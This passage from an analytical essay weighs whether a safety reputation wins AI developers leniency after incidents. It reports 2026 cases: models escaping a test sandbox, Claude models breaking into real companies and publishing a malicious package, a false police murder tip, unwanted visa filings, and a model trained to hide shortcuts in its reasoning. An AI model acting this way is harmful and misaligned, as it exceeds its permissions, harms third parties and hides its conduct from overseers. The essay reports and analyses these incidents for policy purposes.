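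| Arroyos-Calvera and Powdthavee | Random assignment | The same price rise for everyone | An invented company and no real purchases |

A version of the study that used share prices would need far more events than one country's large companies provide. Detecting a saving of half a point would take about 4,400 recalls, and S&P 500 companies had about 15 a year, so collecting enough would take almost 300 years. Including recalls from many countries would reduce that time, as would using a less noisy outcome than share prices, such as the petrol prices that Barrage and colleagues used.

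## AI developers after safety incidents

Anthropic has associated itself with safety more closely than any other large AI developer, so it should have benefited if people judge companies with a reputation for safety more leniently. In 2026 its models broke into real companies' systems during tests and sent a false murder tip to the police. OpenAI disclosed a serious breach the same summer, which allows at least a rough comparison.

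### How the developers present themselves

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in 2021, partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety, and co-founded Anthropic. *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) says the company's safety-first image has reassured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than its competitors'. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) describes the company less favorably, as the industry's "self-appointed safety leader".

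Anthropic's main public commitment is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as its models become more capable of causing harm. In February 2026 the company removed a promise not to train more powerful models unless it already had adequate safeguards. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months. The old promise was good evidence of care because a careless developer would have found it hard to keep. Publishing reports is less demanding, though it gives outsiders more to check. Dropping the promise also protects Anthropic from a hypocrisy penalty for breaking it.

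OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's Frontier Safety Framework work similarly. Each company tests its models for dangerous abilities and sets out the safeguards it will add if it finds them. All three developers have such a document, so having one is weak evidence that a developer is more careful than the others. California now requires large developers to publish one, so doing so no longer counts as CSR under Godfrey's narrow definition.

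A developer's admissions about its own mistakes may be better evidence. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google described a training run in which it accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. The model mentioned fewer shortcuts but took more of them without saying so.

### Break-ins during security tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models had then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began to check its own tests for similar incidents.

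*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, describes how the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In each, its model Claude was playing a game that involves breaking into a fictional computer system. Anthropic stated in its instructions that there was no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment.

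In the most damaging case, a model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, the model Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it within about an hour. In the third, a research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the target as real.

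Anthropic contrasted these incidents with OpenAI's, arguing that its own models had gone through an open door instead of breaking out, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. That argument moves them closer to bad luck on Minor and Morgan's scale.

Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation on 9 September. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took harmful actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that in July "we should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed.

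Anthropic also reported a fourth break-in, from January, which its first search had missed. The new search covered about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

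The correction may have earned Anthropic some goodwill, since people in the experiments on hypocrisy went easier on those who admitted their own failings. But it also made the comparison with OpenAI look premature. Lin-Hi and Blumberg would expect more blame once it became clear that the fault lay partly in the models, because Anthropic could no longer blame the harm on circumstances.

### False forms on real websites

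In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious but stranger behaviour. It lists four kinds of case, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and others in which it worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency.

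One of the forms was a tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the tip arrived on 18 July and does not seem to have taken up police time. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable", Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

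Anthropic's agents also sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications after practice versions of the site failed to load, according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026). The table shows how long after each incident the public learned of it.

| Incident involving Anthropic's models | When it happened | When the public heard | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
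| Three break-ins during tests | From April 2026 | 30 July | Three to four months |
| Fourth break-in | January 2026 | 9 September | Seven to eight months |
| Visa applications | May and August 2026 | October | About five months |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 9 October | Almost three months |

Most of these delays seem to have come from failing to notice the incidents. Anthropic found the first three break-ins on 24 July and publicly disclosed them six days later. It took more than two months to discover the false tip, then less than three weeks to tell the police. Slow detection is evidence of poor monitoring, which customers and officials may find easier to forgive than the dishonesty that slow disclosure would suggest.

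A developer that searches harder for incidents will have more to disclose. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents a year and finds nine of them, while another has 30 and finds three. If both publish everything they find, the first will look three times as dangerous although it had a third as many incidents. Comparing the number of incidents published by Anthropic and OpenAI therefore cannot show which company is safer.

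### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On the day that Anthropic published its October report, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which independently evaluates AI models.

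OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and outsiders cannot easily check either account. The dispute harmed no customers or bystanders, so it is hard to compare with a break-in. It matters because outsiders depend on staff and evaluators to tell them whether a developer's account of an incident is complete. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, even accurate disclosures from OpenAI will be less credible in future.

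Anthropic responded to its break-ins by giving METR more access. An initial eight-week agreement lets METR examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview staff, who may share confidential information. Like Mattel's decision to let Sethi inspect its factories, the added access is fairly good evidence of care, but it came after the harm, so any credit Anthropic earns for it is for candour.

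A reputation for safety can also help a company attract staff in years without a crisis. The State of AI, an industry news site, describes a researcher named Coxon who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its safety reputation. He later told a newspaper that the work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead. This is one person's view, but it suggests that researchers inside the company judge it by more than its public commitments.

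### Public trust

Americans' opinion of AI had worsened by August 2026. Gioino cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up sharply from the year before. Trust in businesses' use of AI had also fallen after two years of gains. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes.

She also credits Pew with finding that most Americans think AI is advancing too fast, but her link leads to a press release on another website, so the figure needs some caution. The finding is plausible because AP-NORC reported much the same in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026).

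These questions are about AI in general or its use by business, so the answers do not show whether people trust Anthropic more than OpenAI, or whether that changed after the break-ins. Gioino's article also appeared before Anthropic's September and October disclosures.

Even a poll that named the companies would need careful reading, because whether a good reputation helped depends on which comparison matters. Suppose 40 percent of people trust one developer and 30 percent trust another, and after similar incidents the figures fall to 32 and 24 percent. Measured in percentage points, the more trusted developer lost more (eight, against six for the other), which could suggest that its good reputation hurt it. Measured proportionally, the losses are equal, since each developer lost a fifth of its supporters. The first developer is also still more trusted after the incidents.

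Press coverage gives little sign that Anthropic's brand led reporters to treat its incidents differently from those of other developers. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) presented Anthropic's July disclosure and OpenAI's together, as raising questions about how AI developers in general secure their tests. Anthropic had tried to distinguish the two cases in its own report.

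### Business customers

Anthropic's business customers probably know more about its safety than the public does, and have more to lose. The company courts these customers by emphasising safety and depends on a few of them for much of its revenue (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Large buyers can ask for technical details and negotiate guarantees, so they need not rely as much on a general reputation.

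Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, considers safety at Anthropic "central to its brand". In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, he describes AI models going rogue as an operational risk that grows as they gain access to real systems. He expects an incident to hurt a developer through lawsuits, slower deployment or lost trust among business customers. He also thinks Anthropic needs to embed itself so deeply in those customers' work that they could hardly switch. If it succeeds, customers may stay after an incident because leaving is too expensive, and their loyalty will be poor evidence of forgiveness, as the loyalty of Volkswagen owners was.

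A safety reputation could make some customers react more strongly to an incident. If Anthropic's models turn out to be as risky as others, a bank that chose them because they seemed less risky loses its main reason for the choice, unlike a bank that chose them because they write good code. To find out whether this effect is larger than the reputation's protective effect, a researcher would need to know why customers chose a developer as well as whether they left.

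### What investors can tell us

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company had sold them at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). Its last private funding round had valued it at $965 billion. The shares opened 34 percent above the offer price that day and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*).

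These figures could mean that investors were lenient, since they paid more than expected 40 days after Anthropic's report on the false forms. They may equally have cared far more about growth than about a police tip. The price doesn't show what they would have paid for a company with the same sales and incidents but a worse reputation.

The figures can also support the opposite view. Shortly before the listing, *AI's four colliding crises* (Pandey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's projected valuation was roughly $600 billion below what investors had envisioned months earlier. But at the time, investors doubted that the industry's spending would pay off, and the AI chipmaker Nvidia had fallen 13 percent in a week as its chief executive left.

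A fall of $600 billion from about $2 trillion is 30 percent. At the upper end of most estimates from the share-price studies, a good record would reduce the loss by two percentage points, or $40 billion. That would more than pay for a great deal of safety work, but nobody could detect that difference in a 30 percent fall with several other causes.

The shares have moved just as sharply since the listing. *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (Almazora, 2026) reported that they fell 8.5 percent on their first full day of trading, during a wider sell-off in AI companies. Four days later they fell 13 percent, to below the offer price, and *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (Inquisitr, 2026) reported that the cause was not immediately clear.

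An event study of the incidents is impossible because Anthropic had no public share price when it disclosed them. For a study of a future Anthropic incident, a researcher would not have the 120 days of ordinary trading used in MacKinlay's example until about May 2027. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has been listed for years, but an AI safety incident would have to be very serious for its effect to stand out among everything else that affects Alphabet's share price.

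### How the White House responded

According to Cross, the White House responded to Anthropic's October report through an AI task force that President Trump had created days earlier. The task force told AI companies to disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents immediately and to cooperate with law enforcement, and called this "not optional".

The demand was not clearly lenient or harsh towards Anthropic. It also covered competitors that had admitted nothing, so it did not single out Anthropic, but Anthropic received no exemption for its candour. Unlike the regulators that Toffel and Short studied, the White House does not seem to have offered lighter treatment to companies that report themselves, perhaps because it had no long record of past violations to help it judge whether a confession was believable.

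The demand could nonetheless benefit developers that already disclose their incidents. If competitors also have to search for problems and publish them, an honest developer will no longer look worse just because it searched more thoroughly.

### The Pentagon dispute

The US government's most serious action against Anthropic in 2026 concerned the company's principles rather than an incident. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, particularly mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

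The first break-in had already happened by then, but Anthropic did not discover it until August, so it cannot have influenced the government. Anthropic's visible commitment to limiting harm had led to a penalty before anyone outside the company knew of an accident.

The courts have disagreed about the case. In August a federal court in California ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel supply chain risk designation under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Developers need some such ability to restrict harmful uses, so the ruling makes an ordinary safety tool look suspicious to a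 military customer. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

Godfrey's formula for the premium leaves out the possibility that good conduct provokes opposition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 20 percent chance of a serious incident each year, and that its reputation for safety would save it $1 billion if one occurred. The reputation is then worth $200 million a year as insurance. If the developer's stance on safety also creates a 5 percent yearly chance of losing $5 billion of government business, the expected cost is $250 million a year, which exceeds the benefit by $50 million.

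On the other hand, a stance is better evidence of sincerity when it hurts the company. A company that only wanted to look responsible would probably have given in to the Pentagon, so the dispute may have strengthened Anthropic's moral capital among people who share its concerns. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that the military ban could put off some investors and attract others. AT&T's donations to Planned Parenthood also could not please everyone, but AT&T, unlike Anthropic, backed down.

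### Warnings in the prospectus

Before selling its shares, Anthropic had to publish a prospectus that included a list of risks to investors. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risks in the 335-page document, compared with 38 in the prospectus of more than 250 pages from SpaceX, which had gone public earlier in the year.

Anthropic warns that its public positions on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It might face enforcement that similar competitors do not, or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The company does not promise to change its views. It also warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends, and that customers could delay purchases or demand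 extra protection in their contracts.

Anthropic told investors, who could sue if it misled them, that officials might treat it more harshly, rather than more leniently, because of its principles. But companies list even unlikely risks, because leaving one out can be expensive and including it costs little. Anthropic's statements about what has already happened are more informative. It says its positions "have attracted" criticism from influential politicians, and in September Trump had called Amodei a "perfect little angel" in a hostile post. That sounds like resentment of a company that seems to think itself more virtuous than others, though the two sides had been in conflict since at least February.

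The damage from an AI catastrophe could exceed what all insurers together could cover. Goodwill would not cover the rest, because at best it saves some of a company's relational wealth, and the claims for damages could be many times larger than the company's whole value.

### Whether talk of safety makes AI look dangerous

Gioino argues that Amodei damages the whole industry by associating his company with safety, because this implies that AI is unsafe. She compares AI companies with airlines. According to research by the historian Richard Popp, airlines had unwritten rules by the 1930s against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance in advertisements, since any of these might make passengers think of a crash. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s with a campaign about its security. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland,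 killing 270 people.

Amodei rejects the idea that warnings from him or other chief executives have turned people against AI. He thinks people are sceptical because the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases.

Both explanations fit the polls, which fell while Amodei was issuing warnings and before AI had cured many diseases. People had many other reasons for distrust in 2026. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November, according to Pandey, and OpenAI's breach had made the danger seem less hypothetical. Amodei also has an interest in an explanation that clears him of blame.

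The airline comparison has its own weaknesses. Passengers can do little about the risk of a crash, so an advertisement that mentions it only worries them. Amodei's warnings are partly aimed at governments, which can act on them. Airlines could also leave safety out of their advertisements without neglecting it, because regulators and engineers were dealing with it elsewhere. And the fact that one campaign preceded one bombing is not evidence that the campaign made passengers react more strongly.

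If Gioino is right, a developer could still gain from talking about danger. Suppose such talk lowers public trust in every developer by five points, but the one doing it regains three for seeming responsible. That developer ends up two points worse off than before, but three points ahead of its competitors. If buyers will use some company's AI anyway, this may benefit the developer while harming the industry.

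One company's crisis can also damage others in its industry, as Volkswagen's did to other German carmakers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any advanced AI could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation that would harm its business. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have been rehearsing for a backlash after a catastrophe, according to an Axios report cited in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic prepare for public backlash after catastrophic AI event* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that it runs such exercises but said it did not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic did not comment. The companies are apparently not relying on their good reputations to protect them, which is sensible because the public may not distinguish between developers after a disaster.

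### Leniency, a hypocrisy penalty or neither

The argument that Anthropic was treated leniently rests on how little its incidents seem to have harmed it. Its models broke into several organisations' systems, and within months it completed the largest share sale in history. Its main safety commitments and its openness may have persuaded investors and customers that the incidents were bad luck. But OpenAI also stayed in business after its breach, and a booming market protects companies whether or not they are careful.

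Anthropic may have faced a hypocrisy penalty because the incidents concerned safety, which was central to its brand. It had presented itself as the careful developer, compared itself favourably with OpenAI and then had to retract part of the comparison. Politicians and journalists have mocked its claim to virtue. Yet Trump's conflict with the company began before it had disclosed any of these incidents, and the Philadelphia police objected to a delay that would have annoyed them whoever was responsible.

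Neither effect has been shown, and a closer comparison of Anthropic with OpenAI would not settle the matter. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to escape, while Anthropic's already had internet access, so any difference in reactions could reflect the severity of the incidents. Anthropic also disclosed most of its incidents itself after actively searching for them. If people were lenient, they may have been rewarding this candour rather than its earlier reputation.

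Spillovers are a further problem. Suppose an incident lowers public trust in the developer responsible by eight points and in its competitor by five. A researcher who subtracts the competitor's fall from the developer's will find a loss of only three points. Barrage and colleagues could use areas without a BP station for comparison, but AI has no such areas because the same news about the same few developers reaches everyone.

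Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's. Its October report came out on the day of the dismissals at OpenAI, so a survey taken the following week would have picked up reactions to both events.

The White House's reporting demand could eventually produce better evidence. If developers report incidents promptly and describe their severity the same way, researchers will be able to compare how customers and officials responded to similar incidents at developers with different reputations. They would still have to account for how hard each developer looks for its own mistakes.

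## How the hope of leniency shapes spending on safety

AI developers can spend money in the hope of leniency even though nobody has shown that they receive it. If they expect customers and officials to forgive a company that looks careful, they have a reason to spend money on looking careful, whether or not it also prevents harm.

### Whether companies seek the protection

Jia, Gao and Julian (2020), in *Do firms use corporate social responsibility to insure against stock price risk?*, point out that a company might have taken up CSR under pressure from campaigners or governments and gained reputational insurance by accident. Testing whether companies take up CSR for the insurance required something that exposed some of them to more risk at random.

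They used an experiment by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on short sellers, who sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back for less. Under the "uptick rule", a short seller could not sell below the last price. If the last sale was at $28.05 and buyers now offered $28.00, the seller had to wait until someone would pay $28.05. From May 2005 to July 2007 the SEC suspended this rule and a similar one for a randomly chosen third of the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares.

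Jia and colleagues found that these companies increased their CSR more than the others did, by reducing their CSR concerns, and that the CSR reduced short positions against them. Lu, Yu and Zhang, in *Short selling pressure and corporate social responsibility performance*, used the same experiment and also found an increase, but in their study the companies mainly added strengths and published more CSR reports. The difference matters because KLD's strengths, unlike its concerns, are a poor guide to how much a company will pollute. Lu and colleagues conclude that managers were trying to create a positive image to deter short sellers.

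The experiment probably did not expose companies to much extra risk. In *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*, Black, Desai and colleagues (2024) note that by 2005 the uptick rule delayed short sales only by minutes, and they found that suspending it did not increase short positions or lower share prices. The extra CSR probably did not keep short positions down, though Jia and colleagues could argue that it did. When the SEC dropped the rule for everyone in 2007, short positions against the remaining companies did not rise relative to the first group, even though the remaining companies had not built up the extra CSR. Managers may still have feared short sellers, but Black and colleagues found no sign of opposition from managers in the business press or in letters to the SEC.

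Researchers have also used this one experiment to examine more than 400 outcomes, according to *Reusing Natural Experiments* (Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues, 2022). Chance alone would make about 20 of them look significant. Heath and colleagues recommend that once an experiment has produced 20 findings, any new estimate should be at least three times its standard error. Many published results do not meet this standard. Black and colleagues found minimal support for four prominent studies of earnings, investment, audit fees and executive pay. A follow-up, *The Road to False Positives* (2024), found that none of the main results from ten studies survived a simple test.

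One study of the experiment reported that companies cut investment in workplace safety. Together with the CSR results, this would suggest that companies were improving their image while neglecting safety, but the experiment is too weak to support either finding.

There is somewhat better evidence that companies do good after doing harm. In *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility*, Kotchen and Moon (2012) followed 2,914 US companies between 1991 and 2005, counting the strengths in KLD's ratings as responsible conduct and the concerns as irresponsible conduct. When a company's concerns rose by one standard deviation, its strengths rose by about 0.10 standard deviations the next year.

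In the working paper, Kotchen and Moon break this down by area. Companies with more environmental concerns added environmental strengths, perhaps to repair the damage. Companies with more governance concerns, such as high executive pay, added strengths in five other areas but not in governance. Companies with more concerns about product quality and safety, the area closest to an AI developer's incidents, did not detectably add strengths in that area.

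The link between harm and CSR is small, and it may not be causal. Analysts who look harder at a company in trouble may also find more of its good deeds. Kotchen and Moon called the relationship causal in their working paper but dropped the word from the abstract of the published article. A company that spends on CSR after causing harm could also be apologizing for that harm rather than insuring itself against the next event.

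### A developer with $10 million to spend

Even a developer that sincerely wants to avoid incidents may save more money by looking safe than by preventing them. In an invented example, a developer has a 10 percent chance each year of an incident that would cost it $1 billion in lost customers, fines and other penalties. It can spend $10 million on substantive safety work, which lowers the chance to 8 percent, or on cosmetic work, which makes people more lenient and cuts the cost of an incident by a quarter.

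| Spending | Chance of an incident | Cost of an incident | Expected loss | Saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 10% | $1 billion | $100 million | |
| $10 million on substantive work | 8% | $1 billion | $80 million | $20 million |
| $10 million on cosmetic work | 10% | $750 million | $75 million | $25 million |
| $10 million on each | 8% | $750 million | $60 million | $40 million |

Cosmetic work saves the developer $5 million more than substantive work, although incidents are just as likely as if it had spent nothing.

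The developer also has to consider that people may find out. Let *d* be the probability that an incident exposes the work as cosmetic, and suppose that exposure raises the cost by half, to $1.5 billion. The expected loss in millions of dollars is then

10% × [(1 − *d*) × 750 + *d* × 1,500] = 75 + 75*d*,

so cosmetic work saves 25 − 75*d*. It beats substantive work only if *d* is below about 7 percent. Above 20 percent it saves less than the $10 million it costs, and above one third it backfires, because the developer would lose less if it had done nothing.

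Lawyers and journalists search a company's records after a serious incident, but they would have to show that its safety work had achieved nothing. That is hard when the work is technical, so the chance of exposure could be as low as 7 percent. Managers who expect to have left by then may not worry much about exposure anyway.

Evidence from the oil industry fits the idea that *d* matters. Luo and colleagues found that generous companies had more spills, but only of the kind the companies could control, and only in states where they faced weak scrutiny. If the donors had just been handling more oil, their other spills should have increased too. Each $100,000 in donations was associated with between $160,000 and $1.9 million of damage from further spills the next year, according to Carlson School of Management's *Carlson Faculty Show The Dark Side of Corporate Philanthropy Reputation Insurance*.

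Successful cosmetic work also makes prevention less valuable to the developer, as charity does in Minor's model. Without cosmetic work, lowering the chance of an incident from 10 to 8 percent saves $20 million. If cosmetic work cuts the cost of an incident to $750 million, the same reduction in risk saves only $15 million. The developer in the example should still buy both, but if prevention cost $17 million, it would be worth buying only without the cosmetic work. Cosmetic work has this effect even without moral licensing or carelessness.

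The developer's calculation leaves out harm to others. Suppose an incident would also do $4 billion of damage to people with no dealings with the company. Substantive work would prevent an average of $80 million of that damage a year, while cosmetic work would prevent none. This difference doesn't affect the developer's profit unless the law makes the developer pay for the damage.

The example shows only that cosmetic work can pay better, not that it usually does. If substantive work lowered the chance of an incident to 7 percent, it would save $30 million and be the better investment even if nobody exposed the cosmetic work. A discount of a quarter is near the low end of what Hong and colleagues estimated for bribery fines, but nobody has measured how much leniency an AI developer gets for its safety work.

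### Why the two kinds of work are hard to tell apart

The same kind of safety spending can reduce risk or mainly improve a company's reputation. Testing a model for dangerous abilities reduces risk if a bad result would delay the release or lead to better safeguards. If the company would release the model unchanged whatever the result, publishing the tests mainly makes the company look careful. The value of a safety framework depends on whether the company would follow it when doing so is expensive, and outsiders may not find out until the situation arises. A research paper can describe a method that prevents accidents across the industry or one that nobody uses, including the company that paid for it. Outside auditors may examine the systems most likely to fail, or only the documents that the company chose to show them.

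The company may not know whether its safety work is cosmetic either. Researchers can sincerely believe in a method that turns out to prevent nothing, so the work can be cosmetic without a cynical motive. A company that runs tests only for publicity may still discover a danger and fix it.

Much visible safety work probably does some good, which makes it harder to criticise. Suppose a $10 million testing programme lowers the chance of an incident from 10 to 9.5 percent and, because it impresses people, cuts the cost of an incident by a fifth. It would save the developer $24 million, compared with $20 million for the purely substantive work. The developer would choose the testing programme and could truthfully say that it reduces risk, although the substantive work would prevent four times as many incidents.

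Rewarding the visible part of a job can reduce effort on the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of a school that pays teachers according to test scores. Teachers may then spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests do not measure. Likewise, factory workers who are paid for each item they make may neglect the machines. The two tasks compete for the same hours, so a stronger reward for one draws effort from the other. MIT Sloan quotes Holmstrom as saying that quality is harder to measure than quantity.

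Outsiders can count a developer's papers and read its framework, but they are unlikely to hear about an engineer who persuaded managers to postpone a launch, or to notice an incident that did not happen. If customers and officials give credit only for what they see, a developer has a reason to move its best safety researchers to visible projects. Even a rich company faces this choice, because good researchers are scarce.

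Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards for competing tasks should be, and that sometimes a fixed salary is best. For AI, this would mean giving developers little credit for visible safety work. But a teacher on a fixed salary will probably still teach, whereas a developer that gets no credit for safety may do very little of it. Their conclusion that employers should give easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks to different people is easier to apply. A developer could have one team publish research and another prevent incidents, and not judge the second team by its publications.

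### How a safety brand can lead to real work

Safety branding can improve safety by attracting people who care about it. Suppose the $10 million of cosmetic work also brings in researchers who lower the chance of an incident from 10 to 9 percent. The developer's expected loss falls by $32.5 million to $67.5 million, and the expected harm to outsiders falls by $40 million, half as much as it would with the substantive work. These researchers may also object or leave if they find that the company's safety work is only for show.

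Companies may also use CSR to manage their staff, so their spending on it isn't necessarily all a bid for leniency. *Corporate Social Responsibility as an Employee Governance Tool* (Flammer and Luo, 2017) examines whether companies use CSR to engage employees and discourage shirking and absenteeism.

Branding can also hold a company to its promises, because breaking a well-known one is expensive. If *d*, the chance of exposure, is 60 percent in the example, an incident costs the branded developer $1.2 billion on average. Lowering the chance of an incident from 10 to 8 percent is then worth $24 million, compared with $20 million without the brand. A safety brand therefore gives the developer more reason to prevent incidents if *d* is above one third, and less if *d* is below that.

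BP's green advertising does not seem to have bound the company in this way. In *Advertising as Insurance or Commitment?*, an earlier version of their study of the Deepwater Horizon spill, Barrage, Chyn and Hastings (2014) conclude that the advertising worked as insurance, because drivers punished BP less where it had advertised more. If the advertising had worked as a commitment, drivers would have punished BP more in those places.

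AI developers might be easier to hold to their promises than BP was. BP's advertisements mostly conveyed an attitude, whereas a promise not to train a model without certain safeguards is specific enough for outsiders to notice if the company breaks it. But the company can withdraw such a promise before keeping it becomes a burden, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

A reputation for safety may also help fund prevention, because a developer that wins customers by seeming safer has more money for safety work, and its safety staff can argue that their budget brings in revenue. But that argument is stronger for work that customers can see, and the company doesn't have to spend the extra revenue on preventing harm.

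### Which numbers the remedies change

Outside audits, incident reporting and liability would change different numbers in the example. The table shows how much the developer would save by spending $10 million on each kind of work, assuming an incident does $4 billion of harm to outsiders.

| Situation | Substantive work saves | Cosmetic work saves |
|---|---:|---:|
| No remedy and no chance of exposure | $20 million | $25 million |
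| Audits raise the chance of exposure to 20% | $20 million | $10 million |
| Half of all incidents stay secret | $10 million | $12.5 million |
| Strict liability for harm to outsiders | $100 million | $25 million |
| Liability only for carelessness, with courts that believe cosmetic work | $100 million | $125 million |

Outside audits make exposure more likely. They would not have to be very good, since even a 10 percent chance of exposure makes substantive work the better choice here. But an auditor that the developer chooses and pays has a reason not to offend it. Auditors may also focus on what is easy to check, such as whether a company ran its tests, rather than on whether it acted on the results. A lax audit could make matters worse, because an outside certificate makes cosmetic work more convincing.

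The US may soon require some outside checks on AI. After winning both chambers of Congress in November 2026, Democrats began preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI systems, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). These tests would reveal some dangers directly, but they would not show whether a company monitors its own agents properly.

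Incident reporting makes it harder to keep incidents secret. If half of them stay secret and cost the developer nothing, substantive work saves only as much as it costs. Full reporting would double that saving, but also the saving from cosmetic work, so it would not by itself make substantive work the better choice. Reporting also gives developers a reason not to look too hard for their own mistakes.

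The White House's demand that developers disclose incidents is the closest the Trump administration has come to imposing a requirement on them, according to *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026).

Liability makes the developer account for harm to outsiders. How well it works depends on what the developer has to pay for. Under strict liability, looking careful does not reduce the damages, so cosmetic work still saves only $25 million, while substantive work saves $100 million.

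If the developer has to pay only when it was careless, cosmetic work can keep its advantage. If such work persuaded courts as easily as it persuades customers, they would cut the whole $5 billion cost by a quarter, which saves $125 million. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) describes a proposal that could create a similar problem by requiring companies to demonstrate that they are taking reasonable precautions. Unless officials check those precautions carefully, companies will choose the ones that are easiest to demonstrate.

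Several members of Congress want to expand liability. In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Supporters argue that this would give companies more incentive to prevent such attacks (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has drafted a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hawley disagrees with much of his party and the White House on the issue (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

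Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push developers into their customers' lines of business. Developers who publish a model for anyone to download cannot monitor its users or withdraw it, so they could owe damages for harm they could not stop. Developers who sell access to a model might prefer to offer the finished product themselves if they have to pay for their customers' mistakes.

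Even under strict liability, a developer worth $50 billion can lose no more from an incident that does $500 billion of damage than from one that does $50 billion. It therefore has too little reason to prevent the worst incidents, unless it has to buy insurance from a company that inspects its work. Strict liability also gives developers more reason to hide incidents, because doing so can save them from paying damages as well as from bad publicity. Strict liability would therefore need to come with a reporting requirement and serious penalties for concealment.

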